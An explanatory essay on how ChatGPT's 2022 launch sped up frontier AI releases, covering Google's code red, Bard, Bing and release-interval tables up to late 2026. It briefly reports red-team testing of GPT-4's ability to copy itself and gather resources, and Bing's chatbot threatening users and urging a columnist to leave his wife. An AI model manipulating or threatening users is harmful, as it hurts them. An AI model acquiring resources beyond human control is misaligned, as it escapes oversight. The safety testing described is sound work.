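# ChatGPT's launch and the shortening of frontier AI release cycles

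## Frontier models and how they were released before ChatGPT

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. Nearly all such models since 2019 have been large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce text (and later code, images and speech) in answer to a request. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. Google declared a "code red" within weeks, and the leading companies have since released new models at ever shorter intervals.

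Why they did so is disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded with safe AI as a stated purpose, and observers disagree over whether such companies set the pace, followed it or resisted it. Another view gives rivalry a smaller role and attributes the speed to computing power, money and new training methods. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how companies make a model, what they promised at the start, and how they released models before ChatGPT.

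### From base model to release

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and has it predict each next word. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions are slightly better. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable product. For GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

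Much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the base version of GPT-4 did as well on average as the post-trained version on multiple-choice exam questions. But the outside experts OpenAI brought in to look for dangers had trouble getting the base version to show the behaviour they wanted to test. Post-training made the model controllable enough to sell and to test properly.

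Safety testing overlaps with post-training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than fifty, for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The experts reported problems, OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards, and testing started again. OpenAI described this process in GPT-4's system card, a document that reports a model's abilities, safety tests and known risks. OpenAI put the safety work before launch at six months, and its staff gave Fortune (2023) about the same figure.

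Six months still left gaps in the testing of GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather resources without human help. The versions it tested were bad at this. However, it never had access to the version that OpenAI released, and it could not train the model further to see what else it might do. OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgement would require both the released version and further training. OpenAI ran its own adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, though it had tested similar versions earlier.

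Which of these stages can a company in a hurry shorten? There is not much it can do about pretraining once a run has begun. The amount of calculation follows from the size of the model and the quantity of text, so the end date moves only with more chips, better methods or a smaller model. What a company can save is false starts. OpenAI trained small models with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted a curve to their results:

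$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constant *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to the small runs. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss accurately. Extensive trial and error is not feasible with a model this large, so it is important to be able to settle choices on small ones.

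Post-training and testing are easier to shorten or extend because neither has a natural end. Testers can always do another round, and the model will run whether they get two weeks or six months. A company can also skip pretraining by giving an old base model new post-training, or start on the next base model while testers are still working on the current one. It can hold back a finished model, too. A shorter gap between two releases may therefore come from more chips, smaller steps or overlapping work, none of which has to reduce safety testing. But it may also come from less testing or less waiting, and an outsider cannot tell the cause from the length of the gap alone.

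### What the companies promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In its earliest tax filings, it described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026). It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money.

OpenAI's best-known statement on racing is its 2018 charter, which covers the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it worried about the late stages of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger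 would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing is narrow. It covers only the last stretch before AGI, OpenAI itself would judge which rivals qualify, and it doesn't address how often to release products before then. The promise to stay at the cutting edge applies all the time, but it is about building capable models, which a company can do without releasing them. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of the company's principles by its chief executive, omits the promise to stop competing. Its closest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

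Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its former vice-president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. At least nine more OpenAI staff joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Several of the group had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship in 2020 (a company's flagship is the most capable general model it offers the public at a given time). When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it called itself an AI safety and research company and expected to focus on research for the time being.

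Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. Its 2021 certificate, quoted in Willison (2026), gave that purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing, keeps that purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

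*Core views on AI safety* (2023) is Anthropic's fullest account of its reasoning on racing. Anthropic wrote that rapid progress might trigger competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy AI systems. But it thought it had to work with frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones. It called this a difficult trade-off, because safety research must not speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. Anthropic said it rarely published its capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and it had held back the first version of its model, Claude, in 2022. Anthropic published the essay in March 2023, two years after its founding and three months after ChatGPT's launch, so it is the company's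 later account of its motives.

Google, a search and advertising business, had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. DeepMind was founded in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it in 2014. Google merged the two laboratories in April 2023 under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Google DeepMind (2023) presented the merger as a way to accelerate progress and to develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) reported it as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

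A safety-focused company is a developer whose founding or governing documents name safe AI development as its purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this definition, and Google does not. Nobody could have predicted either company's release schedule from its documents, because both companies feared a race but had also decided they must stay near the front of the field, and those two commitments can justify either launching a model early or withholding it for a year.

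### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's main releases of the period came in these steps:

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Anyone, by download |
| May 2019 | GPT-2, 355 million | Anyone, by download |
| August 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million | Anyone, by download |
| November 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Anyone, by download |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Approved applicants, through OpenAI's servers |
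| November 2021 | GPT-3 | Any developer in a supported country |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Paying ChatGPT users, and developers from a waiting list |

OpenAI already had all four versions of GPT-2 when it announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but it released only the smallest. It feared that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce the model, but that withholding it would initially limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss the implications. In May it named this method "staged release", which meant releasing a family of models gradually and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

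*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the next day that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, with some arguing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that the field was still split over whether withholding the model had been a smart precaution or a stunt.

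Others caught up quickly. Six months in, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Some developers were following OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models, held back its larger models, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) also describes Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish their replica, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 anyway to complete the experiment.

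OpenAI's restraint influenced several other groups for about half a year. The evidence is real, but it comes from OpenAI itself, which wanted the experiment to look worthwhile, and it mostly concerns students and research groups, who had few customers to lose by waiting.

Whether the fear was justified is harder to settle. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by the end, though it acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. Altman now calls the worry misplaced and credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive models early and often so that society and the company can learn from their use. He is judging in hindsight and has a stake in that policy, and his view doesn't establish what a careful developer should have done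 in February 2019.

With GPT-3, OpenAI controlled access by user instead of by model size. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and approved customers used an API to send it text from their own software and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, the model was too large for most organisations to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model. In 2022, the parameters of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company opened a hosted version (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, and kept a waiting list for seventeen months. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the list, it credited better safeguards.

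GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, 1,006 days after the GPT-3 API opened. The gap is shorter if one counts the improved models that OpenAI offered in between under the name GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was still a large step up from GPT-3.5. It scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. That delay made up only about a fifth of the 33-month gap between releases, so caution about releasing a finished model does not explain most of the gap.

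### Setting, following and resisting the pace

Whether a company set, followed or resisted the pace of releases depends on what would have happened otherwise. A company set the pace if rivals released earlier because of it, followed if it released earlier because of rivals, and resisted if it released later than it could have.

The order of release dates doesn't prove that a company set the pace of releases, followed it or resisted it. A company that launches first hasn't set the pace if its rivals would have launched when they did anyway. Two companies can launch in the same week because both got the same new chips the year before. Showing that a company resisted requires comparing its launch date with the date its own model was ready, because the last company to launch may just have finished its model late. A company can also hold back a finished model either out of caution or because it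 fears for an existing business, and both explanations are possible for the chatbots that Google had built but not released before ChatGPT.

We can't observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT, so the evidence must be indirect. It consists of what executives wrote and said at the time, when models were released relative to one another, and what rivals did when a company held back a finished model.

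A company can do more than one of these things, even with a single model. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, partly, it said, because it feared a race that would lower safety standards. It was resisting to the extent that it could have launched sooner. It also asked expert forecasters how the way it launched the model would affect the speed of AI development elsewhere. They predicted that either waiting another six months or publicizing the launch more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI, which called this kind of forecasting experimental, launched in March. If the forecasters were right, OpenAI was setting the pace with the same model it had held back. If it had also skipped a last round of tests because it was worried about a competitor, it would have been following as well.

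## The launch of ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI built ChatGPT by giving further post-training on conversations to GPT-3.5, which developers could already use through the company's API. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on it. One of them, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, said that ChatGPT scored about the same as the company's earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. The launch on 30 November 2022 made it possible for anyone to talk to one for free, without writing code.

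OpenAI had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot using the older model first, and gave them two weeks. They launched ChatGPT in thirteen days, according to a New York Times column reprinted in Khaleej Times.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

Karen Hao, a journalist who has long covered OpenAI, traced the hurry to a false rumour. OpenAI executives heard that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot and ordered staff to launch their own within two weeks. Anthropic was still holding Claude back and did not release it until the following March.

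Hao's November 2023 article on OpenAI in The Atlantic, written with Charlie Warzel, drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. They may not all have known about the rumour, and readers can't tell how close to the decision those who did were. The New York Times column, published nine months earlier, partly supports Hao's account. Its anonymous sources said that some executives worried rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They did not single out Anthropic, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also says Altman pushed the launch to beat competitors, but it comes from the same magazine as Hao's article and may not be independent of it.

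Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the company saw ChatGPT as a "research preview", a way to show a more polished version of two-year-old technology and to find its flaws through public feedback.

By its own account, OpenAI nearly abandoned the chatbot earlier in 2022. In *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled that the first beta testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right training data and returned to the general one almost as a last resort. Forbes, as quoted by Willison (2025), also linked the change of mind to the growing popularity of tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

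The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) has the most detail on the argument over timing. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two researchers on the project, remembered colleagues who wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. Meta had just withdrawn its own research chatbot, Galactica, three days after launch because it made up research. Fedus and Kim said Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC the executive team spent an entire meeting on whether to release the chatbot at all. According to OODA Loop's report of his account, OpenAI was short of chips and thought of itself mostly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses, and Altman favored "just trying it".

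Unlike Hao's account, this one names its sources. But everyone quoted in it worked for OpenAI, most of them spoke after ChatGPT had become famous, and wanting to learn from users is a more flattering motive than wanting to beat a rival.

The two accounts are compatible, and the New York Times column gives both motives. Wanting feedback is a good reason to launch before GPT-4, because OpenAI could use the lessons to improve it. It doesn't explain as well the two-week deadline that made the team cancel its Thanksgiving plans. But the deadline could also have an innocent explanation. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, recalled thinking that they would release it, go on holiday and look at the results afterwards, which makes sense if nobody expected much to happen. Kahn suggests that OpenAI may have timed the launch to help it raise money, as it was in the middle of a large funding round.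 OpenAI called the timing a coincidence, and the dates seem to be the only evidence against this.

OpenAI probably brought the launch forward because it feared competitors. Journalists at two publications heard this from insiders, though possibly from some of the same ones. The claim that the competitor was Anthropic depends on Hao's reporting. If she is right, OpenAI was reacting to a rival that had no launch planned.

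### A million users in five days

OpenAI prepared server capacity for 100,000 users. That was also the highest guess in a staff betting pool on the first week's users, according to Hao and Warzel's article, as quoted by Willison (2023). In an internal poll that The Verge describes, most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues thought the person who suggested a million was being wildly optimistic. The tests had given little reason to expect more, since only around a tenth of the about fifty friends and family members who had the prototype used it every day. Many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch.

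ChatGPT's servers crashed within hours of its launch, while the team in San Francisco was asleep and users in Japan were trying the chatbot. It passed a million users within five days. Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new sign-ups by 5 December. After two months, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day.

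ChatGPT also changed what OpenAI expected to earn. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against a net loss of $544.5 million. With ChatGPT to attract customers, the company forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. Other AI companies, which had known for years that language models could hold a conversation, now also knew that a very large number of people wanted one that did and that investors would fund it.

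### Why Google had kept LaMDA from the public

Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). The public knew it mainly because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed in the summer of 2022 that it was sentient. In December 2022, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz noted that Google's researchers had also developed ChatGPT's core technology.

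Google said it held LaMDA back because it had more to lose than a start-up. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that wrong answers carried far more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes CNBC's report of the exchange. Gizmodo reported that executives at the meeting also said they did not plan to rush their models out. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a similar account in 2025, telling an interviewer that the chatbot had a lot of issues at the time and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway, according to NDTV.

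Outsiders pointed to Google's advertising business. Ads brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and people click on them while looking through search results. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee running a start-up with competing technology, told Grant and Metz that a user who gets the perfect answer has no reason to click on any ads. His start-up gave him an interest in saying Google was stuck, but the conflict he described was real.

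Google's next move is some evidence about which explanation is right. LaMDA was as liable to invent facts in December as in November, yet Google began preparing to release it, so its flaws alone can't have kept it from the public. Pichai would presumably answer that ChatGPT had changed what people would tolerate, since he says the launch excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". This is plausible, given how readily users forgave ChatGPT's mistakes. But it suggests that Google had been worrying at least as much about its reputation as about harm to users, and the threat to search explains Google's change of course just as well.

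### What the code red changed

Google changed course in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Pichai decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of Google executives, was due to meet to discuss the safety of the company's products. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had his staff throw out the presentation they had spent weeks preparing for this meeting and write a new one over a weekend. He now had to persuade the council to drop its usual caution.

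Pichai also reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products until a conference that Google was expected to hold in May. Grant and Metz based this account on a memo and an audio recording, which makes it some of the best-documented evidence that one company's release changed another company's plans.

Google was considering offering early prototypes with lower trust and safety standards to a limited number of users, with a warning about false or offensive statements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* gives a possible limit of 500,000 users. Google would therefore have accepted more risk per user while limiting the number of users.

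Pichai brought in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. They met with executives several times in December, reviewed the AI product strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products and a version of its search engine with a chatbot in 2023. These details come from a New York Times report based on a slide presentation and two anonymous insiders, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023).

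Pichai later denied that he had issued a code red, though he allowed that other people at Google had probably sent emails saying there was one, as Search Engine Journal reported. The denial is about the label and who used it. He confirmed that he was telling teams to move urgently, and he did not dispute the reassignments. (Three years later the roles were reversed, when Altman declared a code red at OpenAI two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, according to Fortune (2025).)

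### Bard and Bing

Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology for its search engine, Bing, which had about 3% of the market, compared with more than 90% for Google. News of the plan leaked in January, and Microsoft set an event for 7 February. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February (Search Engine Land, *Why a Google search revolution never happened*). Bard ran on LaMDA, and Google called it an experimental service (Fortune, 2023). At first only selected testers could use it.

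In a promotional demonstration for the announcement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Astronomers noticed the error, and on 8 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Dean had warned staff about this kind of mistake two months earlier.

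Google opened Bard to the public, through a waiting list in the United States and Britain, on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Bard used a small, efficient version of LaMDA rather than the full model. According to The Decoder, Pichai compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He presented starting with the smaller model as a cautious way to learn what people would ask before improving it. The smaller model was also cheaper to run, which matters to a company that might have to answer billions of queries a day.

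Microsoft's chatbot was more capable and caused more trouble. OpenAI said only that it ran on a "next-generation" model, but Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that the model was GPT-4. Some of the public had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name, while OpenAI was still finishing months of testing.

In long conversations, the Bing chatbot could refer to itself as Sydney, an internal code name, argue with users, or produce insults and threats. In mid-February it produced messages telling Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that the trouble tended to start in sessions of fifteen or more questions, and on 17 February it limited users to five questions per session and fifty a day. Microsoft had evidently not tested long, personal conversations well enough, although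 users were almost certain to try them.

Neither Microsoft nor Google withdrew its chatbot. Microsoft kept Bing's running with the new limits and soon began to relax them, and Google opened Bard to users six weeks after the error that took $100 billion off Alphabet's market value. Meta had withdrawn Galactica after three days the previous November, though the only harm was some fabricated science and a lot of criticism. Microsoft and Google probably kept their chatbots available because, by February, withdrawing them would have meant losing users to ChatGPT.

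### Which launches did ChatGPT hasten?

The table lists the main launches that followed, what already existed when ChatGPT appeared, and whether ChatGPT seems to have brought each launch forward.

| Launch | Date in 2023 | Situation on 30 November 2022 | Hastened by ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | 7 February | Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's next model | Perhaps slightly |
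| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March | Trained, with release planned for early 2023 | No sign of it |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March | Built but withheld | Probably |
| Bard (Google) | 21 March | LaMDA built but withheld | Yes |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 10 May | Its predecessor, PaLM, was seven months old | Its use in products, yes |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 18 July | Training had not begun | Possibly |
| Grok (xAI) | November | xAI did not exist | Probably |
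| Gemini 1.0 (Google) | 6 December | Google Brain and DeepMind were still separate | Probably |

The evidence that ChatGPT sped up a release is strongest for Bard. Internal documents show that Google had the model, had chosen not to release it, and changed its mind within days of ChatGPT's launch. Pichai's claim that Google would have launched a few months later anyway may be true, but it would still mean that ChatGPT brought the date forward, and nothing from 2022 shows that Google had already set a launch date.

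By contrast, ChatGPT's success after its November 2022 launch did not speed up the release of GPT-4, a much better model, the following March. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and was planning to release it in early 2023 before it decided to launch ChatGPT, and GPT-4 came out roughly on schedule. If anything, ChatGPT gave OpenAI a reason to wait, since the company already had the most popular chatbot in the world.

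Microsoft was also already working on the new Bing when ChatGPT launched. Jordi Ribas, who ran engineering for Bing, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous summer, and that this had persuaded his team to rebuild Bing around it. ChatGPT's popularity may have made Microsoft more eager to launch in February, but the project would have existed without it.

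Anthropic opened Claude to businesses on 14 March, the same day GPT-4 came out, though most of the public still could not use Claude. The shared date looks like a deliberate response by one company to the other. Both models had existed for months, so ChatGPT's launch is unlikely to have affected how they were built. But it probably did lead Anthropic to release Claude sooner. Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would speed up AI progress, and this became a much weaker reason to withhold it once millions of people were using ChatGPT.

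Google presented PaLM 2 at its May conference, which the reassigned teams had been working towards. The Verge's *Google needs to stop throwing good money after Bard* described the preceding six months as rough for the company. Google had released the first PaLM in April 2022 and would surely have built a successor eventually, so it is hard to say whether the model itself came early. Its rapid spread through Google's products is easier to explain, since Google announced more than 25 products and features that used PaLM 2, close to the number in the plans that Page and Brin had reviewed.

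ChatGPT's effect on Meta is less clear. Meta's documentation dates the training of Llama 2 from January to July 2023, so the whole project came after ChatGPT. But Meta had been building language models for years and had released two chatbots in 2022, both of which failed. Llama 2 also differed from the other models in the table because Meta let anyone download it and, with some restrictions, use it commercially. ChatGPT may have influenced that choice more than the release date. Grok came from a new company, xAI, which Elon Musk set up in 2023. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. xAI opened Grok to a small group of users in November 2023, after what it described as two months of training. Musk had his own quarrel with OpenAI, but it seems unlikely that he would have started a rival then if ChatGPT had failed.

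ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York. The evidence supports this, since the clearest effects were on models that companies had already built, while new models took longer. Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, partly to stop the two laboratories from duplicating each other's work, and announced in May that their joint model, Gemini, was still in training. It launched Gemini 1.0 on 6 December as a family of three models for different uses (GZERO Media), but did not open the largest to the public until February 2024. After ChatGPT's launch, Google took less than four months to release a chatbot based on an existing model and just over a year to launch a new flagship, with the founders involved and the whole company under orders to hurry.

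## How much the intervals between releases have shortened

The release interval, the number of days between a company's successive flagship models, has fallen by roughly two-thirds at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released a new flagship every 219 days on average between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and has released one every 67 days on average since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Anthropic's flagships came about 150 days apart in 2024 and early 2025, and about 44 days apart in 2026.

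These averages depend on many small decisions about which models to count. Anthropic's 2026 figure would be 60 or 77 days under other defensible choices, and a website that counts every variant shows OpenAI releasing something every four days.

### OpenAI since GPT-4

Most of the dates below up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. Later dates come from company announcements, news reports and Willison's blog, which covers most major releases on the day they come out.

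| Model | Released | Days since previous flagship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 206 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 132 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
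| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

Through the end of 2025, every interval was shorter than the one before it. The five intervals that ended in 2026 range from 49 to 84 days and show no clear trend.

A different list of releases would also be reasonable. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper update that OpenAI previewed in November 2023, would split the first gap into 237 and 189 days. GPT-4.5, which AI News Today dates to 27 February 2025, would split the 132 days between o1 and o3 into 84 and 48, but OpenAI offered it only as a research preview. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, would split the 84 days before GPT-5.4 into 56 and 28. The table omits it because it was a coding model, although it scored almost as well as GPT-5.4 on general capability.

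It is doubtful whether GPT-5.1 belongs in the table. It scored 149.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks into a single capability score, while GPT-5 scored 150.0. If a flagship has to be measurably better than the last one, GPT-5.1 doesn't count, and the next flagship after GPT-5 is GPT-5.2, released 126 days later. Excluding GPT-5.1 removes the 28-day interval, the shortest in the table, and the intervals then shorten steadily only up to GPT-5.

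The intervals also depend on which date counts as the release. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 and released it generally on 9 July. In the announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said the US government had asked for the initial restriction. With the July date, OpenAI's last four intervals are 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, which show no pattern. Using the June date changes them to 49, 64, 69 and 75 days, which looks like a gradual slowdown.

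GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the model on 3 September and that paying users were due to follow within days. OpenAI had also slowed the release to add safety tests. It therefore spent part of the recent intervals waiting or testing, and could probably have released these models somewhat closer together.

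### Anthropic's two lines

For most of this period Anthropic sold three sizes of model: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. In June 2026 it added Fable, which is more expensive than Opus.

| Model | Released | Days since previous model in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
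| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

The date of Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

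The average interval between Opus releases has shortened moderately, from 86 days for the first three intervals to 57 for the last four. The change looked larger in early June 2026, when the latest interval had just dropped to 42 days, but the next two were longer. When Opus 5 came out, 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* described the gap of about two months as matching Anthropic's earlier pace, which is a fair summary of the line since late 2025.

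Opus has not always been Anthropic's best model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-size model released on 29 September 2025, scored 146.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 144.3 for Opus 4.1 the month before, though Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap. A customer who wanted the most capable Claude that October would probably have chosen Sonnet 4.5. Counting it as a frontier release splits the 111-day gap between Opus releases into gaps of 55 and 56 days.

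In 2026 the ranking of models became harder to follow. Anthropic said Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price, but Willison found it ahead of Fable 5 on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Fable 5.1 came out in September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Franzen (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks and cost less. Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in November.

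In 2026, Anthropic released eight models that were arguably its best when they came out, an average of 44 days apart. The average was 60 days for the Opus line alone and 77 days for the Fable line. The 44-day average fits the definition of a flagship best, but it is also the most sensitive to small differences in benchmark scores, since a point or two can decide whether a model counts.

Extending the same rule back to 2024 shows a much larger change than the Opus line does. Claude 3 Opus came out on 29 February 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 112 days later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 249 days after that, and Opus 4 after another 87 days. These three intervals average 149 days. The average fell to 62 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and then to 44 days in 2026. Most of the shortening at Anthropic had therefore happened by the end of 2025, as at OpenAI.

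### Whole-number versions

Counting only whole-number GPT versions avoids having to decide which minor models to include. Epoch dates GPT-3 to 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published the paper describing it. GPT-4 followed 1,020 days (about 34 months) later, or two weeks less if counted from the opening of the GPT-3 API. GPT-5 came 877 days (about 29 months) after GPT-4. By this measure, OpenAI had hardly sped up by the summer of 2025. Most of the shortening until then was in the releases between whole-number versions, such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

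GPT-6 came 392 days, or about 13 months, after GPT-5, which is less than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released three other flagships between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and five between GPT-5 and GPT-6, so the average interval between flagships fell even more, from 219 days to 65.

Anthropic's release intervals have changed less. Claude Opus 4 came 448 days after Claude 3 Opus. The fifth generation followed 383 days later if it began with Fable 5, or 428 days later if it began with Opus 5. Claude 3 had come only 352 days after the first Claude, with Claude 2 in between. If only whole-number versions are counted, Anthropic is slower now than it was in 2023.

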